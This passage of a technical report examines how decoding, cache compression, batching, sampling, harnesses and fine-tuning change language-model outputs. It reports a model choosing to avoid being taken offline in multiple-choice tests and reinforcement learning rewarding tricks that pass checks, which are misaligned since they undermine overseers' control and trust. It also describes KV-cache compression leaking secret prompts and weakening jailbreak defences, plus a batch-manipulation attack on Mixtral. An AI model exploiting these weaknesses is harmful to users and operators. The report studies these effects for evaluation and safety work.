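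Greedy decoding allows a stricter test, because the software accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's top choice, so the text should match ordinary greedy decoding word for word. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) checked this on 1,190 prompts with Orthrus, a system in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafts and checks its own text. The texts matched on 45 per cent of prompts in BF16, 87 per cent in FP16 and 100 per cent in FP32. In BF16, the rate was 88 per cent for correcting English grammar, where few continuations are plausible, and 11 per cent for English poetry. The mismatches did not systematically lower scores on other tasks. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports 94 per cent agreement over 2,700 texts in FP16 with another method, and every divergence occurred where the top tokens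 were nearly tied.

The mismatch arises because a pass over several tokens uses a different routine from a pass over one. Khan and Kumar R, who saw 60 per cent of texts change when they checked four drafted tokens at a time, first tried recomputing one token at a time wherever the top candidates were nearly tied. Even then, 58 of 100 texts differed, because the recomputation used cached keys and values that the wider passes had already written. Rebuilding the cache removed every difference but required about seven passes per token, compared with one in ordinary decoding. They then made every pass five tokens wide, adding filler where necessary, which took little extra computation. Decoding with and without a draft then agreed on all 100 prompts, although both still differed from one-token-at-a-time decoding on 66.

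Some implementations are wrong. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes several that corrupted texts when handling many requests together, for instance by repeating one word, and standard metrics did not reveal the problem. A corrected version matched ordinary decoding 90.8 to 97.3 per cent of the time. *SpecPilot* (2026) argues that requiring identical text rejects sound systems, and that testing task accuracy passes faulty ones. It is more informative to compare the probabilities of the two competing tokens at the point where the texts first differ. In the sound system that *SpecPilot* used as its reference, these never differed by more than a factor of about 1.26, so a switch away from a token that the model was nearly certain of suggests a fault.

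### Relaxed rules that lose the guarantee

The exact rule rejects many reasonable drafted tokens, so developers have loosened it. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the distribution that each loosened version samples from. The table applies the paper's formulas to the two-token example.

| Rule | Methods | Output distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Original speculative decoding | (0.60, 0.40) |
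| Check the draft against a mixture of *p* and *q* | CoS, fuzzy speculative decoding | (0.70, 0.30) for an equal mixture |
| Divide *p* by a lenience factor below 1 before comparing | An option in the original method | (0.75, 0.25) for a factor of 0.8 |
| Accept any token that the large model finds plausible | Medusa's typical acceptance, SpecCascade | (0.80, 0.20) if both tokens qualify |
| Let a trained judge overrule rejections | Judge Decoding, AutoJudge | (0.80, 0.20) if the judge approves the first token |

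In the last two rows, the output follows the draft model entirely, except that text implausible under the large model is filtered out. *DIVERSED* (2026) cites a theorem that any rule that rejects less often than the exact rule must move the output distribution away from the large model's.

How much this matters depends on the task. SpecCascade was 0.38 points less accurate than the large model using the same plausibility cut-off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points less accurate on the much harder AIME. The AIME figure is uncertain because it would be only two answers on a single paper.

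Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five relaxed rules for accepting draft tokens on six benchmarks, with twelve pairs of large and draft models. On average, the rules at their loosest settings accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass, but the answers were 1.54 times as long, which cancelled most of the gain. The median answer grew by only 8 per cent, so a minority of extreme cases accounts for much of the average increase. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of 300 comparisons. Some of these drops must be due to chance, because each problem ran only once at temperature 1, but chance does not explain the average losses of 14 to 21 points for the three most aggressive rules. Part of the loss came from reasoning that hit the token limit before reaching a final answer.

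Relaxing the check slightly can be harmless on the measures tested. The rule in *Hibana* (2026) relaxes the check only for tokens close to the large model's first choice. It accepted 26 to 43 per cent more tokens per pass with no clear loss of accuracy, although the output distribution changed.

### Discarding parts of the cache

The key-value cache grows with every token and can fill a chip's memory during long reasoning. Compression shrinks it by storing each entry with fewer digits or by evicting entries. Eviction doesn't change the weights, but later attention steps can no longer use the evicted tokens' keys and values, so the model computes its next token as if parts of the text were missing.

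Compressing a model's KV cache can make it stop following some of its instructions. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, gave two models of 8 and 14 billion parameters a system prompt with a task instruction and an order not to reveal the prompt, then compressed only the prompt's cache. The models generally kept following the task instruction even under heavy compression, but they increasingly revealed the prompt when users asked for it, which a test of task performance alone would have missed. Several eviction methods had kept most cache entries for the task instruction and dropped more of those for the secrecy order, which came first. At extreme compression the models leaked less again, because too little of the prompt remained to repeat. Putting the task instruction first shifted the damage towards it.

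Compression may weaken safety training in the same way. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that existing compression methods stay accurate on harmless tasks but either fail to defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) or weaken refusals when they evict many cache entries.

Evicting tokens from the cache can also harm long reasoning. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) limited an 8-billion-parameter model to 256 cached tokens. They chose this severe limit because larger ones often made little difference. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 56.7 per cent to between 6.7 and 26.7 per cent, depending on the eviction method. In a separate test, they let the model reason with its full cache, then compressed the cache and asked for the answer. Many compressed versions still answered correctly but gave derivations that did not support the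 answer. Storing the whole cache at 2 bits per number did far less harm, which suggests that dropping tokens is more damaging than storing them less precisely.

The results also depend on which tokens a method evicts. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces some failures to the removal of a few unusually large values, which sends a model into repetitive loops. *Random Attention* (2026) finds that models are most sensitive to losing prompt tokens. At roughly fourfold compression, evicting reasoning tokens at random while protecting the prompt did about as well as methods that score each token's importance. That fits Chen and colleagues' results, where the lost entries were all in the prompt.

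### When one request depends on another

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In each such layer, a small router sends every token to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. If too many tokens go to one expert, the chips holding the others wait. To prevent this, some systems limit how many tokens an expert may take from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

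$$B_e = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{kCBT}{n}\right)$$

for *B* requests of *T* tokens each, *n* experts, *k* experts per token and a slack factor *C*. With two requests of two tokens, two experts, one expert per token and no slack (*C* = 1), each expert has room for two tokens. If all four tokens belong with the same expert, the first request fills it, and the second request's tokens skip the expert or go to a less suitable one. One user's answer then depends on what another user asked. This is a change in the calculation itself, so more precise arithmetic would not remove it.

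Hayes and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this. They tightly limited how much each expert in Mixtral, an open model, could process, then searched for requests that would fill the right expert. These requests changed the model's most probable answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. Mixtral normally has no such limit, so the attack wouldn't work on it, and the attacker also needed control over the rest of the batch. The experiment therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is a practical threat.

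Limits on how many tokens each expert can process can also affect ordinary text. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the tokens dropped under these limits were those late in a sequence, and that this happened more often with instruction data than with general text. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits as a way to speed up trained models. One of its options drops the tokens with the lowest router scores. A token's position in the batch then no longer affects whether it is dropped, but the scores of tokens from other requests still do.

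### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the clearest case from a commercial service. The company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equal quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse.

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Repair |
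|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Routing fix on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault in approximate top-k | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September, then exact top-k |

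The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread load across servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had consistently worse service while others noticed nothing.

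A performance optimisation on the misconfigured TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The compiler fault affected how Claude's sampler finds the most probable tokens, which nucleus sampling requires. The tokens' scores are spread over many chips, so the sampler uses approximate top-k, which is faster than a full sort but can make mistakes among the least probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, ran some steps in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, and these gave different results for which token was most probable. The August update fixed that mismatch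 and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault. This second fault made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. It admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token need not produce a wrong final answer. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, a benchmark run on the same servers can lose at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer changes from right to wrong. That is less than the standard error of 1.8 points on a 500-question test where a model scores 80 per cent. Privacy rules also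 kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. User complaints rose on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Even the first repairs were incomplete. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults. Three days later, it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

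These figures come from the company, which has an interest in how the episode looks and denies ever lowering quality because of demand. But it admits, against that interest, that users got worse answers for weeks after engineers rebalanced servers, optimised a runtime and corrected a sampler's precision, none of which should have made Claude's answers worse.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the software engineer Mike Hearn objects that the company seems to lack unit tests, which check one component on fixed inputs, and plans only more evaluations of the whole model. He has a point, because the code that reproduced the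 top-k fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing the two results could have exposed the fault. But a test of that component alone might still have passed, because the fault depended heavily on the surrounding operations.

The switch to exact top-k also changed the output distribution slightly. Anthropic warns that tokens near the sampler's cut-off may now fall on the other side of it, and that in rare cases users may need to adjust their settings.

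## How much can sampling, prompts and tools change results from the same weights?

A model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token for a given input. Within minutes, a developer can change how the sampler picks a token, what text the model receives, and what other software does with its output, without changing the weights. The effect on results can be too small to detect, or large enough to take a model from failing most of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it.

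### Choosing from the same probabilities

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, which doubles the logits, they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so the first token goes from being 2.7 times as likely as the second to 7.4 times as likely. The tokens keep the same ranking, and all three can still be sampled.

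Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, can make some tokens impossible. The sampler keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen cut-off, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the cut-off is 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the top two add up to 0.91, so the sampler drops the third and rescales the others to 0.73 and 0.27. If the sampler applies a temperature of 2 before the cut-off, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The top two now add up to only 0.81, so the sampler keeps the third. Raising the temperature usually changes probabilities gradually, but here it takes the third token's probability from zero to 0.19.

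Structured output forces an answer into a format that another program can read, such as a form with fixed fields. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format. If only the second and third tokens fit, the sampler must choose one of them, even though the model gave the first a probability of 0.67. This can affect safety, because a format with no place for a refusal prevents the model from refusing in its usual words. Limiting the options in the prompt raises a similar concern. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) examines safety failures in 14 models under multiple-choice constraints. It counts a failure only if the model endorses or justifies a harmful option, not if it only gives the option's letter.

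### Rare answers become likely with enough attempts

If a behaviour has probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A behaviour with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in about 300. A tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

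Repeated sampling helps a developer who can recognise good answers, because the software can generate many and keep the best. It is a problem when even one harmful answer can do damage, however rare such answers are. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without jailbreaks. They collected one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, as judged by another model.

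| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of requests as having produced a harmful answer, even if every answer were safe. The judge was probably more accurate than this, because even if all of Olmo's flagged answers had been false alarms, its error rate on that model's answers would have been only about 2 in 100,000. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge made many more mistakes with that model's answers. The two models that tied at 1.6 per cent on greedy answers ended up ten points apart, so testing only one answer per request had missed a difference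 between them.

These probabilities matter because deployed models receive so many requests. If a model gets a million requests a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, it will produce one such answer a day on average, and at least one on 63 per cent of days.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same probability of failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses it as an approximation and warns that answers from a live service may be correlated, for instance because of temporary server conditions. Estimates of uncertainty that assume independence may then be too narrow. The formula can also mislead when failure rates differ between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts fail 2 per cent of the time and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is 1 per cent, but someone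 who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times has a 43 per cent chance of seeing a failure, rather than the 63 per cent the formula would give. Broadwater also found that models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates over many answers per prompt.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Developers can't run a billion test requests before release, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. They start from each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If *n* requests have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure among them is

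$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few requests with unusually high probabilities of failure often contribute most of this risk, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The researchers found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to fall as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. Testers could therefore see no failures in 1,000 requests and still forecast that a deployment of 100,000 will include a request that fails one time in ten. The method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

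Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. With 1,000 test requests, forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

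Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, and its forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases. All the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, so they do not cover attackers who adapt their requests to the model's replies.

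### How often refusals flip

A single test answer can be misleading even when harmful answers are not rare. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, the numbers that fix a sampler's random choices. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts received different labels across their 20 answers.

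Temperature accounted for part of this, since an average of 19.4 per cent of prompts changed label between seeds at a temperature of 1, compared with 7.8 per cent at zero. Decoding at zero is greedy, so the seed should make no difference, and the remaining flips must come from the server's arithmetic or from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five seeds on 73.4 per cent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6 per cent. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical answers.

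Many of the other flips were between refusing and giving a hedged partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. In a closer analysis of Llama, the unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. By his measure, 89 per cent of the 112 prompts involving copyright were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Larsen found that higher temperatures made fairly small models refuse less consistently, but did not make them more compliant overall. Compliance was lowest, at 3 per cent, at a temperature of 1, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. A developer who lowers the temperature for safety will get more predictable behaviour, but not necessarily more refusals. Larsen notes that larger models may behave differently.

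### What prompts, scaffolds and tools add

Changing the input can affect results more than changing the sampler, because it alters the probabilities the sampler draws from. It can do this by adding computation or information. Tools can also provide access to things outside the model.

Prompting a model to work step by step adds computation, because each token requires another pass through the weights and later passes can build on the tokens earlier ones produced. Including solved examples in the prompt adds information about the task. A scaffold can add both computation and information by running several copies of the model, saving their notes and returning error messages for another try. A search tool supplies facts that may not be in the weights, and a calculator supplies reliable arithmetic. A terminal or an email account allows the model's output to delete files or send messages. Pacchiardi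 and colleagues note that scaffolding and tools change a model's affordances, meaning the actions available to it.

Rewording a request without adding anything to it can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. This extreme case doesn't show the usual effect of rewording, but it does show that a model's response to one wording can be a poor guide to its response to others.

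System prompts can also shift a model's propensities. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions. Some questions tested whether the model would avoid being taken offline. The highest probability of a misaligned choice rose predictably as they tried more prompts, and their forecasts of this maximum were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the more useful cases, where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than the alternative. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in an open-ended task.

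### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses them in terms of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If an enhanced model trained with compute *C* reaches a score that would take compute *C′* without the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

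| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A verifier picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
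| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |

Only the first three leave all weights unchanged. Toolformer was fine-tuned to use its tools, so its gain combines a weight change with a system-level change. The verifier also needs training.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and express little confidence in any single one. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training usually helps with many tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps with few. The estimates also describe old models. Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so a prompt telling them to do so probably adds much less than it did in 2023. The study also doesn't establish how the gains change as models grow or how they add up when developers combine several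 enhancements.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

More recently, ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, one from each of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses described earlier. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the model's notes, and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps its hidden reasoning. These are Astra's best scores in each harness and come from different reasoning settings, so the table compares the two harnesses at each setting.

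| Reasoning effort | Score in Standard harness | Score in Provider Adapter | Cost saving with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 34% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 51% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 44% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 53% |

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7 per cent is not the share of games it solved.

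Both harnesses give the model all the information needed to solve each game. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote dense notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and the next steps of a plan. In the Provider Adapter, it could also continue from its earlier thinking without working it out again.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved scores by using more computation, but the Provider Adapter raised the score and cut the cost at every setting. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens across 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. The improvement therefore came from keeping information that the model had already produced. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.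 More effort did not always help within the Standard harness, where Astra scored lower at the low setting than with no effort.

Astra also played in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

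### Harness effects depend on the model and the task

Harnesses also matter on more practical benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own Claude Code. It also cites differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on an older programming benchmark. By comparison, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

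Some of these gaps may have little to do with the design of the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily blame the harness or the model when the connection was at fault. The study also compares the effect of changing the harness with the variation between reruns of the same one, a baseline that many comparisons omit. It still finds real effects for some pairs of model and harness, but no harness is consistently best, and the direction of the effect depends on the model.

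*SciWorkBench* (2026) found the same when it ran four models on scientific tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but better with Claude Code in physics.

This helps explain an apparently conflicting result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effects of models and harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The statistical model behind that figure gives each harness one average effect for all models. If a harness raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, its average effect is zero. The result is good evidence that choosing a better model usually matters more than choosing a better harness, but it provides little evidence about how far a change of harness can move one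 model's score.

The effect of the scaffold also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models were ranked across different scaffolds, with higher values meaning better agreement. The result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (range 0.004 to 0.58). It is less clear whether better models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found that models with higher average scores varied less across them on one measure of success (correlation −0.73), but found almost no relationship for the share of tasks that earned full credit.

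Harnesses can also change how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving conduct rules for banks. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 82.1 per cent of cases correctly when it had to find the policy by searching, and 93.6 per cent when the harness included a reviewer. It was the least compliant of the four models in the first set-up and the most compliant in the second. The change of harness had no detectable effect on another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash. The evidence that the models respond differently is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), and their confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

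### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

The same kinds of product changes that improve quality can also lower it. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company found that its API, which outside developers use to send requests to the same models, was unaffected.

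The earliest change reduced computation by lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic made it on 4 March because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users could still choose high effort, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The change affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives no figure for the loss of intelligence.

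The next change, from 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that resuming would be cheaper. Because of a bug, it also cleared old reasoning on every later turn. Claude could still see and continue the work, but it increasingly lost its reasons for what it had done, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. This is much like the memory loss that the Standard harness causes in Astra. The bug also made the servers reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. It affected the same two models until 10 April. Again, there is no measured effect on quality.

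On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed. In one of them, this line lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent. The line also affected Sonnet 4.6, but the company gives no figure for it. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

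Only the last of these has a published measurement, a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation out of many. The largest drop in a broad set of tests will partly reflect chance, so this figure may overstate the typical loss. The memory bug may well have done more harm in the sessions it affected. Human and automated code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch it. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and it appeared only after an hour's break, which an ordinary benchmark run would not include.

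The episode supports a narrow version of the claim that system-level changes do not change the model. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer who sent the same input through the API in April would have received answers of the usual quality, because the function from input text to probabilities was the same and only Claude Code's inputs and settings had changed. Even so, programmers who used Claude Code got worse work for weeks, and an evaluation of the model through the API would not have detected it. The claim is weaker for activation steering, one of the techniques on the JRC list, because it alters the intermediate values inside the calculation.

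### Does a better harness reveal a capability or add one?

When a score rises without any change to the weights, the model may have been able to do the task all along. OpenAI argued this in July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games had roughly tripled in the company's own harness. OpenAI believed the official harness's settings had caused much of the model's earlier confusion, because the company had trained the model to work with its past reasoning available. In line with this view, OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives 99.9 per cent as the model's score.

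Astra's results support this view. The Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. It only preserves Astra's own reasoning, which would otherwise be discarded, so it can hardly have supplied the skill. This argument does not apply to every enhancement. A search engine can supply facts that the weights lack, and a separately trained verifier adds its own judgement.

ARC Prize still defends the Standard score. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, where deciding what to write down is part of the problem. Under that definition, Astra's 62.7 per cent measures an ability that the Provider Adapter makes less necessary. The two sides agree on what happened in the games but disagree about whether the benchmark should measure a model's ability to manage its own notes.

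Testing different models in the same harness can help separate the harness's effect from that of the weights. The available evidence suggests that the harness did not supply the capability, because a weaker model would then have done almost as well as a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and condensed messages, far below Astra's scores in the adapter. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games in its own harness, while Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set. The programming and science benchmarks also show that a harness can help one model and not another. Performance depends on how well the model and harness work together, so it can't be attributed to the weights or the harness alone.

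When deciding whether a developer has made a new model, it makes sense to treat a capability revealed by a new prompt or tool as already present in the weights. Otherwise, every new prompt or memory setting could create a new model in law. Safety assessors, however, have to consider the complete system, because that is what answers users and acts on their files. A model with the same weights can do more damage with a terminal than with a text box, and it may follow a bank's rules less reliably when it has to search for them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends choosing the test according to its purpose. Evaluators assessing the underlying model should run it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions vary, while those assessing a product can include its scaffold in the test.

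An assessor of a product still can't know which harnesses other people will build later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Prompts and scaffolds are cheap, so many more people can improve a model this way than can afford to train one. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. When ARC Prize changed only the harness, Astra's score with no reasoning effort rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, and a buffer based on the usual difference between scaffolds would have been far too small.

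## How much do fine-tuning and unlearning change, and how little training is enough?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist in every harness. A developer usually fine-tunes to change one thing, such as how the model writes code or answers medical questions. But the same weights help produce every answer, so training on one task can alter answers to unrelated questions. How far these changes spread depends on the data, the model and the training settings.

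### What a training step rewards

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from what the trainer wants. It then works out how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. These slopes form the gradient, and the step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

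$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the desired text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In the earlier example, the model gives "that" a probability of only 8 per cent as the next word after "So long and thanks for". If "that" is the desired word, and a training step could change the logits directly with a learning rate of 1, the step would raise the logit of "that" by 0.92 and lower those of the other three words by their current probabilities. The probability of "that" would rise to 24 per cent. In practice, training can change these logits only by changing weights, which also changes the logits for other texts.

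Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to copy. The model writes several answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This reinforces anything that earns a high score, including a trick that passes an automatic check without doing the task. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the student does best by matching that split rather than becoming certain of the first word. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list continued training on unlabelled text, which rewards predicting the next token, as the original training did.

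### Low-rank adaptation

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The factor *s* sets the strength of the addition. Suppose *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, *B* is 4,096 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1.6 per cent as many as *W*. At rank 1, they contain 8,192, or 0.05 per cent.

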